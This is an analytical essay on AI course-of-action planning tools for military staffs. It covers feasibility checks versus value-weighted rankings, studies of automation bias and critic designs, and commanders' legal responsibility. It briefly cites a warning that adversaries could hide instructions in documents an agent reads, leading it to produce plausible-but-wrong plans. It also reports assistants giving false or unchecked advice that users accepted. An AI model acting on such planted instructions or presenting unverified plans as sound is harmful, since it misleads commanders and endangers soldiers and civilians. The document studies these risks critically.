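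A high acceptance rate, like the small number of edits at Fort Leavenworth, would mean little on its own. If commanders accepted 95 of 100 options and 10 of the 100 were faulty, they accepted at least five faulty ones.

Some of the research on these systems also comes from people with a stake in them. CDAO, which leads Agent Network, paid for *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer's report on how agents could change military staffs, and Strohmeyer is listed as a director at Scale AI. The report may still be right, but it cannot replace an outside test of the systems.

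Scale AI itself gives good reasons for one. It warns that standard measures of AI reliability are immature, that a convincing explanation can mask an error, and that an enemy could hide instructions in a document an agent reads. A manipulated agent might then produce "plausible-but-wrong" COAs that people approve under time pressure. In another paper, Scale AI calls for more third-party testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in August against severely weakening the Pentagon's own testing capacity in order to adopt AI faster, partly because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust.

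## How checking a plan differs from recommending one

A feasibility check tests a plan against constraints, while a recommendation ranks plans by weighing their outcomes against each other. Scale AI promises both from Thunderforge, and a planner may well see the two results on one screen. Both need estimates and limits, but a recommendation also needs a decision about how much each outcome matters.

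Written out, a check calculates quantities for a plan P, such as its marching time or fuel consumption, and compares each quantity g with a limit b:

P passes if g₁(P) ≤ b₁, g₂(P) ≤ b₂, and so on for every limit on the list.

Checking a plan produces either a pass or a list of the limits it breaches. Recommending one means calculating a value V(P) for every plan and ranking the highest first. V combines casualties, time and ground gained into a single number, so it depends on how much of one is worth giving up for another. Two officers who accept the same estimates and limits must agree on the result of the check, but they can still rank the plans differently without either having made a mistake.

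### One late march and two plans that both work

Suppose Task Force Arrow must march 140 kilometres within six hours, and its column averages 20 kilometres an hour. The march takes 140 ÷ 20 = 7 hours, so the plan fails. This check requires no value judgement, so an officer who opposed the whole operation would get the same answer. The calculation also shows that the plan would work with an average speed of 23.3 kilometres an hour, a route of no more than 120 kilometres, or one more hour, but it doesn't show which of these changes is worth making.

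Now take two invented plans that pass every check and differ only in their expected casualties. Plan A would cost 12 casualties among Arrow's own soldiers and 2 among civilians, and plan B would cost 6 and 9. If a program counts each of its own side's casualties as 1 and each civilian casualty as w, the plans cost

A: 12 + 2w

B: 6 + 9w

Plan A ranks first only if 12 + 2w is less than 6 + 9w, which means w must exceed 6/7, or about 0.86.

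| Weight on a civilian casualty (w) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | B |
| 0.5 | 13 | 10.5 | B |
| 1 | 14 | 15 | A |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | A |

Leaving civilians out of the formula still sets a weight, because it makes w zero and puts plan B first. Minimizing total casualties sets w to one and puts plan A first by a single point. One officer may want a higher weight for civilians because they never agreed to fight, while another may want a lower one because commanders have a special duty to their own soldiers. More data about the enemy or the terrain will not settle this disagreement, so a person with the authority to set the weight has to do it.

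How the formula combines its inputs is also a choice. If it simply adds them, the ninth civilian casualty counts no more than the first, and the total doesn't reflect whether the civilians were warned and had a chance to leave.

Some comparisons do not need w. A plan C that would cost 13 soldiers and 10 civilians is worse than both A and B at any weight, so a program can drop it on the sole assumption that fewer casualties are better. This would be useful when software has produced 300 options, since many are probably worse than some other option in every respect. The commander would still have to choose between plans like A and B.

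The law of armed conflict also limits which plans a commander may choose. It forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If plan B breaks either rule, the commander may not choose it, whatever the value of w and however many soldiers it would spare. The law works like a constraint in this respect, but a program cannot test whether harm is "excessive" in the way it tests a march, because somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage. If both plans are lawful, the commander still has to choose between them.

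A staff can also enter a value judgement as a limit. If it sets a maximum of five civilian casualties, the software will report that plan B fails, perhaps with the same red mark it uses for the late march. The column's speed makes it late, but plan B fails because it exceeds a number that someone chose. A person also set the six-hour deadline and may be willing to change it. A tool should therefore show where each breached limit came from and whether anyone may waive it. Officers using CADET drew this distinction themselves when the program highlighted breaches and left them in the plan.

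### What a pass does and does not establish

The march was an easy case because its speed was given. In practice, speed is an estimate, and a check on an estimate needs a tolerance. Suppose a march will probably take five and a half hours, with a 20 percent chance of taking more than six. Passing the plan means accepting that risk on the commander's behalf. The risk may be trivial if the column is moving to a rest area, but unacceptable if a late arrival by Arrow would leave another battalion to attack alone. A yes-or-no check on an uncertain quantity therefore contains a small value judgement, which the program can avoid by reporting the 20 percent and letting an officer decide.

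Casualty estimates are far less certain than marching times, and they affect the ranking as much as the moral weight does. In the example, the weight at which the ranking changes is

(12 − 6) ÷ (9 − 2) = 6/7.

If plan B would cause 5 civilian casualties instead of 9, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 3 = 2, and a commander who weighs civilians and soldiers equally should prefer B after all. If B would cause 13, the threshold falls to 6 ÷ 11, or about 0.55. A disagreement about two plans can therefore be about facts, values, or both, and a single score does not show which. The distinction matters because research can improve the casualty estimates but not the weight a commander gives civilians relative to soldiers.

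A check can also miss constraints that nobody gave it. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) uses "brittleness" for failures that arise because designers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use a system. An example is the program in DASH-2 that matched infrared weapons to targets without considering cloud. Its options might have passed every test of range and availability.

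A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If the inputs are right, a single breached limit shows that the plan cannot work as written. A pass shows only that the plan breaches none of the limits checked, so the officer needs to see which limits those were. A display that reads "time, distance and fuel within limits; weather and bridges not tested" is harder to misread than a green tick, though it is clumsier.

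### "The machine said it was okay"

People may still take a passed check, or even just a confident proposal, as approval. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025, in a course for the staffs of theatre armies, the Army's headquarters for whole regions. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experience, the organizers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset. The players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

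Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first idea one encounters. In their judgement, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

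The player treated a proposal as if it were the result of a check. Donovan had generated a plan, but there is no sign in the account that any program had compared it with the available resources. An ordinary program could have added up the plan's demands and made that comparison before the players saw the plan. That would have removed this error, though perhaps not the habit of deferring.

In the other exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf report, on July 1, Army strategists in training had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But they left Taiwan out of their analysis, and the software never suggested that they consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about possibilities for which they have no precedent, and that more prompting will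 not help.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The students also missed Taiwan, and the scenario did not mention it. One omission by one 2025 model cannot establish what all such models are unable to do "by design". A simple test would have been to ask the model directly which regional issues the proposal had neglected. The exercise does show that a person and a program can overlook the same issue, and when they do, having one review the other's work gives false assurance.

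Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report no rate of deference and no scores for a comparison team. In the first wargame, the players found the flaw themselves, and only one is on record as deferring to the machine. Earlier trials add little evidence. The officers at Fort Leavenworth changed few of CADET's entries, but they may have agreed with them. In the test of Weasel, five of 18 participants repeated the program's deliberate omission. Automation bias in military planning is therefore a well-founded worry, but none of these studies measured how common it is.

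### Responding to the user's plan, or proposing one

One suggested remedy is to have the person plan first and the software respond. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, describes programs that work this way. The user proposes a decision or course of action, and the system points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives. A report by DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, describes such critics as suitable for users who are unwilling to cede decisions to a machine. It adds that they can operate with limited knowledge, since a program can detect that the guns are out of range without being able to plan a whole attack.

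An AI critic can recommend changes to a plan as well as check whether it is feasible. "The guns are out of range" reports that the plan exceeds a limit, while "a northern route would be better" is a recommendation. The two kinds of comment can look alike on a screen, so a critic needs to distinguish them as much as any other tool does.

The best-documented comparison of such designs comes from civil aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested three versions of a program for rerouting airliners in flight. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, took part. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave everyone the same four cases in the same order.

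In the *sketching* version, pilots drew a route by clicking on the points it should pass through, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time. This version is the closest of the three to a feasibility check, although it only gave pilots figures and didn't critique their routes. In the *on-request* version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The *automatic* version included both functions and also suggested a route at the start of each case.

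| Number of pilots, out of ten, who | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took the efficient northern direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: took the slower but safer southern route | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All the pilots' routes in Case 1 were reasonable, but most of the sketchers stayed farther from a line of thunderstorms. Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each group looked at the map. A pilot who builds a route leg by leg has to zoom in at each turn. At one turn, the zoomed map showed how close the shorter leg came to the storm, which prompted sketchers to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country and saw that it avoided the storm. They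 had the same data, but their task didn't lead them to look closely.

In Case 2, the suggestions helped. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind display, and four flew south around the storm into strong headwinds. That route used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

Case 3 included a situation that the researchers knew the program would handle badly. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, and its automatic suggestion ran between two severe thunderstorms that could merge. Four pilots in the automatic group took that route, compared with one sketcher. Layton and colleagues emphasize this difference but report no significance test for it. With ten pilots in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The result fits the idea that proposals mislead people, but it is weak evidence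 on its own.

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, so they did not accept the computer's suggestion blindly. Several of them drew the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near its end, and then accepted the computer's route without examining it as strictly. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Telling users to consider alternatives might not have helped, because these pilots had already done so.

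Some people who drew their own routes also chose badly. One arrived at the same poor route by choosing each point separately and never comparing complete routes. Another flew all the way around the storm, which took 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

A planner cannot know in advance whether a situation resembles Case 2, where the program accounted for wind that people overlooked, or Case 3, where the pilots knew more about how storms behave than the program took into account. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that people should do more of the work by hand. They suggest that the computer find the best route on each side of the storm and leave the comparison to the pilot, who would have to look at the weather. They also warn that people may fixate on the routes they are shown. The equivalent for a military staff would be a program that presents the best plan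 of each distinct kind and shows its expected losses separately instead of adding them into one score.

In Case 4, the northern route saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, while the southern route kept well clear of a storm that was moving north-east. A third of the pilots chose the southern route, accepting the extra time and fuel for the added safety. Layton and colleagues found no objective way to say who was right. The program could calculate the fuel exactly but could not determine which route was better, because the pilots weighed fuel and safety differently or disagreed about what the storm would do.

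Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a genuine critic in a medical laboratory. One group of technologists used it while identifying antibodies, and a control group worked without decision support. Over four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). This shows that a critic can help trained people, but not that critics work better than programs that propose an answer, because the control group had no such program. Antibody identification also has a correct answer, whereas a critic could check only part of a choice like the one between plans A and B.

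### An assistant that cost its users attention

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the simulation company CAE and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Although it was called an analysis assistant, the tool recommended what to do next and did not wargame options, so it belongs with tools that generate and recommend courses of action.

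It used three OpenAI models. When a scenario began, o1 wrote a complete plan, drawing on open US Army training manuals. Whenever something happened, o1-mini turned this plan into a suggested next step, usually within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered the user's questions.

Ten CAE employees without military experience used it to guard an industrial site, responding to intruders, attacks, false alarms and other incidents. They had one drone, one patrol boat, one security guard, one armed unit and one emergency vehicle. Each participant played four rounds, with five or fourteen threats and with or without the assistant. The researchers varied the order of the rounds to balance out the effects of practice.

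| Share of threats | 5 threats, no assistant | 5 threats, assistant | 14 threats, no assistant | 14 threats, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |

The assistant improved none of these results. In the busy rounds, participants investigated about two fewer of the fourteen threats when they had it, a significant drop (corrected p = 0.006). Eye-tracking data suggest that the assistant drew their attention away from the simulated site. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, and in the busy rounds they watched the site for 312 seconds, down from 386 without it. The paper concludes that performance was "comparable across conditions", which is fair for threats resolved and response times but understates the drop in investigations.

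This is a different problem from automation bias. The participants asked the assistant only about one substantial question per round, and nothing suggests that following its advice led them to serious failures. The advice took up their attention and helped them little. The study did not test a check that runs in the background and interrupts only when a user's order breaches a limit. Such a check might demand less attention, though frequent false alarms would bring the same problem back.

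Most of the advice seemed credible to the researchers, but they did not measure its accuracy, and some of it was false. When asked, the assistant said that more armed units were available, although its instructions listed only one. It also placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water. An ordinary program could have caught the first error by comparing the answer with the list of units. Price and colleagues recommend checking future outputs against rules, doctrine and physical constraints. The assistant had no access to the units' positions, so it could not work out which one would arrive first.

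The study tested ten civilians on an unfamiliar task, so it cannot show how trained officers would fare. The right response was also much the same for every threat, so an adviser had little to contribute, and the assistant presented its advice as dense text in a basic window. Price and colleagues acknowledge these limits. How much attention the advice takes up is still worth testing with officers, because a staff in a crisis has even less attention to spare.

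### IFPV: a check, a simulated enemy and a score

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, built a system at Zhengzhou University in China that keeps checking and recommending in separate stages. It plans air attacks in a two-dimensional simulation, in which bombers with fighter escorts try to destroy a command centre behind layers of air defences. It works as follows:

1. An agent called Pathfinder proposes several routes.
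2. An agent called Analyst estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time for each.
3. An agent called Planner turns the routes and estimates into timed actions for every aircraft.
4. A rule-based Validator tests the plan against limits on resources, timing and the logic of the actions. If the plan breaches one, the Validator returns the details and Planner repairs the plan.
5. The system runs the plan many times against a simulated enemy that responds to it.
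6. It combines the results into a Plan Quality Score and ranks the plans.

The fourth step is a feasibility check in the strict sense, and the sixth is a recommendation. The fifth step estimates what would happen, which provides facts for ranking the plans without deciding how much each one matters. Huang and colleagues added the rule-based check because language models can produce conflicting actions, impossible manoeuvres and plans that exceed the available resources.

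The fifth step improves on the scripted opponents of FOX-GA and COA-GPT. The enemy uses a language model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained further on simulated battles to predict where the attacking aircraft would go. The training gave extra weight to predictions about valuable targets such as bombers. The attackers cannot change their plan during the battle, which keeps the test focused on the plan but makes the attack more rigid than a real one.

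A plan's performance depends heavily on which enemy it faces. The researchers ran plans from several commercial language models against three opponents: one that followed fixed rules, one directed by the general-purpose model GLM-5, and one of their own.

| Source of the plans, and difficulty | Success against fixed rules | Against GLM-5 | Against the IFPV opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
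| Gemini 3.1 Pro, easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3, difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |

In the easy setting, Gemini's plans succeeded in every run against GLM-5 but failed in about half the runs against the IFPV opponent. A staff that tested them only against GLM-5 would have missed those failures. In the difficult setting, they succeeded in 73 percent of runs against GLM-5 and 51 percent against the IFPV opponent. Changing the opponent can also reverse a ranking. In a further test with seven plans, Plan 3 succeeded most often against an enemy without a trained prediction model (84 percent) and Plan 1 least often (62 percent). Against an enemy with an ordinary prediction model, Plan 1 succeeded most often (90 percent) and Plan 3 least often (50 percent). Some of this difference may be chance, but a commander who saw only one ranking would have had no reason to suspect that the plans ranked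 differently against the other enemy.

The abstract claims a 19.4 percent improvement in mission success over a single language model. This is a rise from 72 to 86 percent, or 14 percentage points, and the researchers measured it against the fixed-rule enemy, not the stricter one they had built. Against the stricter enemy, their plans succeeded in 61 percent of runs and Gemini's in 49 percent. The abstract also says that the stricter enemy raises the average share of failed attacks by 31.8 percent compared with the fixed-rule enemy, but in the paper's comparison of plans from four commercial models, the average rises only from about 66 to 71 percent.

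Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans without simulation. The experts' ranking matched the simulation's except that they swapped the top two plans, while the language model's ranking differed on four of the seven. The researchers take the swap as a sign that experts cannot replace simulation. With only seven plans and no real battle to compare against, it could equally well mean that the experts were right about first place and the simulation was wrong.

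The Plan Quality Score adds the value judgements. In simplified notation, it is

score = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation from the planned routes,

where the cost is itself a weighted sum of aircraft lost and ammunition used. Someone had to decide how many missiles are worth one aircraft and how much extra success justifies losing another. The paper does not state the values chosen. The formula contains no term for civilians, which is understandable in a simulation that has none. Applied to plans A and B, however, a score of this kind would give w the value zero and put plan B first.

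The system already calculates each plan's success rate, aircraft lost and ammunition used before it combines them into a final score. It could show a commander those figures, along with the opponent the plan faced, and leave out the score.

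## What a commander's responsibility requires of a planning tool

A commander who chooses one plan over another answers for the casualties among soldiers and civilians that follow. "Answers for" can mean three things. Military doctrine makes commanders accountable for everything their units do. The law of armed conflict places duties on anyone who plans an attack. Criminal law can punish commanders for crimes committed by the people under them. People who argue about military AI often confuse these meanings, although each has different consequences for software.

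### Doctrine, Article 57 and command responsibility

U.S. Army doctrine allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility. At Fort Polk, Colonel Bell let a plans officer describe the defence and a language model write the first draft of the order. If that order had sent a battalion into its own side's artillery fire, Bell would have had to answer to his superiors even if the mistake was not his. Navies apply the same idea strictly, and a captain whose ship runs aground often loses the command even if he was asleep at the time. A headquarters is likewise responsible for a march table whether a program or a lieutenant produced it.

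Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. They must take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimize, harm to civilians when choosing weapons and tactics. They must not launch an attack if they can expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

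The word "plan" extends these duties beyond the commander, since a major who works out a course of action (COA) for an attack is also planning it. States have disagreed about which ranks the duties bind. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that they bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

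"Feasible" means something different in Article 57 than in military planning. In planning, a COA is feasible if the unit has the time, space and resources to carry it out. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, which Britain and several other states define as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Suppose Task Force Arrow can reach a village in four hours and shell it on arrival, and a program correctly reports that the plan is feasible. Arrow could also take twenty minutes to send a drone ahead and see whether families are still there. If the planners leave the drone out, the plan still passes the program's check, but they may have breached Article 57. Planners who see only the word "feasible" on the screen may confuse the two meanings.

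Command responsibility is a doctrine of criminal law. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let stand the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. Under the modern rule, superiors are liable if they had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

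A program does not fit this rule because it is not a subordinate. It cannot form criminal intent, and a commander cannot discipline it or hand it over for trial. The doctrine still applies to the people who use it. If a targeting officer deliberately uses software to attack civilians and the commander ignores the reports, the officer counts as the subordinate and the program as a weapon. A commander who personally orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order itself, even if software suggested the attack.

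| | Commander's responsibility | Article 57 | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | The commander | Everyone who plans or decides on an attack | A superior with effective control |
| What it covers | Everything the command does or fails to do | Verification, precautions and excessive harm | Subordinates' crimes |
| Does it require fault? | No | Yes, a failure to do what was practicable | Yes, knowledge or culpable ignorance, and inaction |
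| What changes when software plans | Nothing | The people must be able to verify what it proposes | Nothing, since software is not a subordinate |

### Is there a responsibility gap?

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. It is fair to hold an operator responsible for a machine only if the operator can predict and control what it does. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so neither its designer nor its operator can fully predict it. The paper concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one can fairly be blamed.

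Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be blamed when such a weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned that the weapon would sometimes choose targets they had not foreseen. If the weapon is really autonomous, the commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

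A planning tool differs from Sparrow's weapon because somebody has to adopt its plan. A commander who reads a COA and orders it has made a choice, which answers most of Sparrow's argument but not all of it. When CADET turned an officer's twenty tasks into 500 actions, the officer approved all of them, probably without thinking about most of them or knowing everything he had chosen.

Another reply is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable tool takes responsibility for the risk, as an artillery officer does for shells that land off target. The comparison is good, but artillery officers have firing tables that show how widely the shells scatter. Nobody has published the equivalent for Thunderforge, Agent Network or COA-GPT. A commander who does not know whether a tool is wrong once in ten times or once in a thousand can hardly be said to have accepted the risk.

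Marcus Schulzke (2013) proposes dividing responsibility among the people who build, deploy and direct autonomous weapons. His proposal matches how armed forces work, but the shares can become so small that nobody feels responsible for the result. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that some harms will have no culprit and argue that this is not always wrong. If engineers build a bridge to an agreed safety standard and an extraordinary flood destroys it, nobody is necessarily at fault. Their argument depends on an agreed standard, which course-of-action software does not have.

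Doctrine closes the gap by holding the commander responsible for the outcome in any case. This carries a risk that Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure even after having little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

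One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of automation. In both cases much of the public blame fell on the operators' errors.

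Elish's objection applies more strongly to some officers in a headquarters than to others. A general who orders 1,000 strikes in a day can slow the pace, ask for more reviewers or forbid the software, so holding the general responsible is fair. A major who has ninety seconds to approve each item, on a screen someone else designed, has far less control. Investigators who later conclude that the major "over-relied on AI" may be describing the behaviour correctly but blaming the wrong person.

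### What the officer must be able to see, change and refuse

It is fair to hold officers responsible for a plan only if they have enough control over it. Five requirements for the tool follow from this.

**The tool should show its assumptions and sources.** An officer can't verify a target from a symbol on a map, so for each fact that matters to the plan, the tool should show where it came from, when someone last confirmed it, and whether the program filled it in because the information was missing. A language model's own explanation is no substitute. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that these models invent justifications that fit what the user expects and do not reflect how they reached the answer. It cites research in which unfaithful explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. COA-GPT's paragraph on why its plan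 is feasible and acceptable is this kind of explanation, so staff should give it little weight until they have checked the underlying figures.

Forecasts need the same treatment. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that reports how often unrest followed when certain indicators appeared in the past. The second lets an officer ask whether the past cases resemble the present one and how many there were. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to almost 100 percent if unrest followed in 9 out of 10 cases, but is about four points wide if it followed in 900 out of 1,000.

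**The commander should set the risk limits and the weights.** The ranking of plans A and B depended on how much a civilian casualty counts relative to a military one. If the contractor supplying the tool chooses that weight, it makes part of the commander's decision. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the general problem "delegated infopolitik", meaning that political and ethical choices are built into a system's design, where commanders cannot see them. A tool can prevent this by having no default weights and ranking plans only after someone with authority has entered them. It should also mark the limits that come from a higher headquarters, since a colonel may not relax a general's restriction on civilian harm.

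Few commanders would type in the value of a civilian's life, and a number entered under pressure may not express what they believe. This is a good reason for the tool not to require numbers. It can instead list each kind of harm separately and leave the comparison to the commander, who then sets the priority by choosing a plan.

**The tool should show every breached limit and record every waiver.** CADET left breaches in the plan for officers to resolve, because many were risks a commander could reasonably accept. A modern version should record who waived a limit, when, and why. It should not allow a waiver for an empty fuel tank or for a rule that forbids attacking civilians. The commander must judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, usually with advice from a military lawyer.

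The record later helps establish what the planners knew, which is what matters under Article 57, but it can also create the kind of scapegoat Elish describes. If it contains only a name and a click, investigators have someone to blame but cannot judge how much choice that person had. It should therefore also preserve what was on the screen, which alternatives the officer could see, and how long the officer had to decide. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat suggest "narrative audits", which turn a commander's reasoning into an accountable record. Explaining a decision in a few sentences might take half a minute. At 300 decisions a day, that would take two and a half hours, so a command would have to reserve the practice for its most serious choices.

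**The officers need time to review.** When software produces as many options as the programs in DASH-2 did, a headquarters has to discard or postpone most of them, assign more reviewers, or use options that nobody has properly examined. Using unexamined options may sometimes be right in an emergency, but the commander should have to order it openly. Otherwise it will happen without an order, as tired reviewers begin to click faster. According to reports cited by Probasco and colleagues, Israel used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, then changed its policy and stopped reviewing their outputs one by one. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control when AI shortens the time in which people can intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can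 authenticate, critics warn*).

**The staff must be able to plan without the tool.** A commander who depends on a program cannot refuse its advice. Networks also fail and suppliers can withdraw, so Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want units to keep an analogue fallback. They also argue that AI can weaken what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Officers develop this ability by practising judgement, so those who mostly approve a machine's plans may never acquire it. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and on evidence from other fields, such as the case of the Flight 447 pilots. An army could test it by having some staffs plan every third exercise by hand and comparing them after a year with staffs that never do.

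### When withholding a recommendation costs lives

All five requirements slow a headquarters down, and delay can kill people too. Someone who believes software already plans better than officers do could object that commanders are protecting their own role at the expense of soldiers and civilians. That objection is hard to dismiss, because the best program in DASH-3 produced viable plans twice as often as the human planners did.

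A commander cannot know how much review a machine's plan warrants without knowing how often the tool is wrong. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a plan contains a serious error that would cause 40 additional casualties, and that a thirty-minute review would always find it. The review then prevents 0.05 × 40 = 2 casualties on average. If the unit is under fire and suffers one casualty every ten minutes while it waits, the delay causes three, so the commander should skip the review. The review would be worth the delay if the chance of an error were above 7.5 percent. At 10 percent, for example, it would prevent four casualties on average.

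Withholding a recommendation can also be harmful when no difficult value judgement is involved. Suppose the tool finds a plan D that would result in 5 casualties among soldiers and 1 among civilians, fewer of each than plan A or plan B. A designer who hid D to protect the commander's independence would be accepting avoidable casualties. The tool should point out D at once, even if nobody has asked, and show the estimates behind it.

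One could argue that Article 57 may eventually require commanders to consult such a tool. If a proven program can find, in one minute, a way to take an objective with less danger to civilians, using it is a practicable precaution. But no published trial has shown that a machine's plans kill fewer people than a competent staff's. Until one does, this argument is a good reason to test whether the tools' plans do so, but a weaker reason to defer to them.

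The objection does change how a tool should make recommendations. The tool can state the condition on which its advice depends, for example that plan A is preferable if a civilian casualty counts at least 0.86 times as much as a military one. The commander can then use the calculation without letting a machine accept risk, which Bell's captains refused to do.

### Rules for the unit that uses the tool

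A well-designed screen does not help much if untrained people use it for the wrong job, so Probasco and colleagues address their advice to commanders. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published closely related criteria. Both the advice and the criteria begin with three areas a commander should examine.

- *Scope:* whether the users know exactly what the system is for. Tools fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, and an all-purpose chatbot tempts people to use it for tasks that nobody has tested.
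- *Data:* whether the training data support the system's conclusions. An enemy hides and deceives, and wars are rare, so the data are often thin or skewed.
- *Human-machine interaction:* what the people and the program can do together, including the effects of bias, overconfidence and pressure from the organization.

Under these criteria, a check of march times would pass fairly easily, because distance and speed follow well-understood rules. A forecast that a COA has a 70 percent chance of success would need much more scrutiny. Probasco and colleagues place such forecasts in the same category as predictions of political instability, and cite a review which found that few models of tactics or operations have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. That finding is also a reason to doubt the simulators that scored plans in FOX-GA and COA-GPT, as well as the same kind of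 forecasts by human staffs, which are validated even less.

CSET recommends five measures. Commanders should set criteria for when and where a unit may use the system, much as they set rules of engagement, and be ready to withdraw it when conditions change. Operators should train on the system and, if it supports lethal decisions, pass an examination. The unit should be certified regularly and keep records of the system's performance. A Responsible AI Officer should oversee AI safety. Units should document errors and harm, and at least some of the reports should be made public so that others can learn from them.

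The comparison with rules of engagement is the most useful of these ideas. A commander could permit COA generation during an exercise or a slow campaign, restrict the tool to feasibility checks in a crowded city, and switch it off when the enemy starts feeding it false reports. But neither publication tests whether its measures work or specifies who should set the weights in a ranking. A certified operator with a safety officer nearby could still hand the commander a ranking that gives no weight to civilians.

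Existing US policy covers planning software only in part. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles state that its personnel remain responsible for developing and using AI, and that the technology's methods should be traceable. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, last reissued in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That directive applies to weapon systems, not to programs that draft or rank plans for a person, and no comparable directive appears to set rules for those programs. Officials have promised that commanders will remain in charge of every Agent Network decision, but the promise does not specify how much time or information commanders will have.

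### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The strike led to a public dispute over whether artificial intelligence was to blame. It was a targeting error, not a failure of course-of-action planning, but it raises the question of who is responsible when people and software prepare an attack together.

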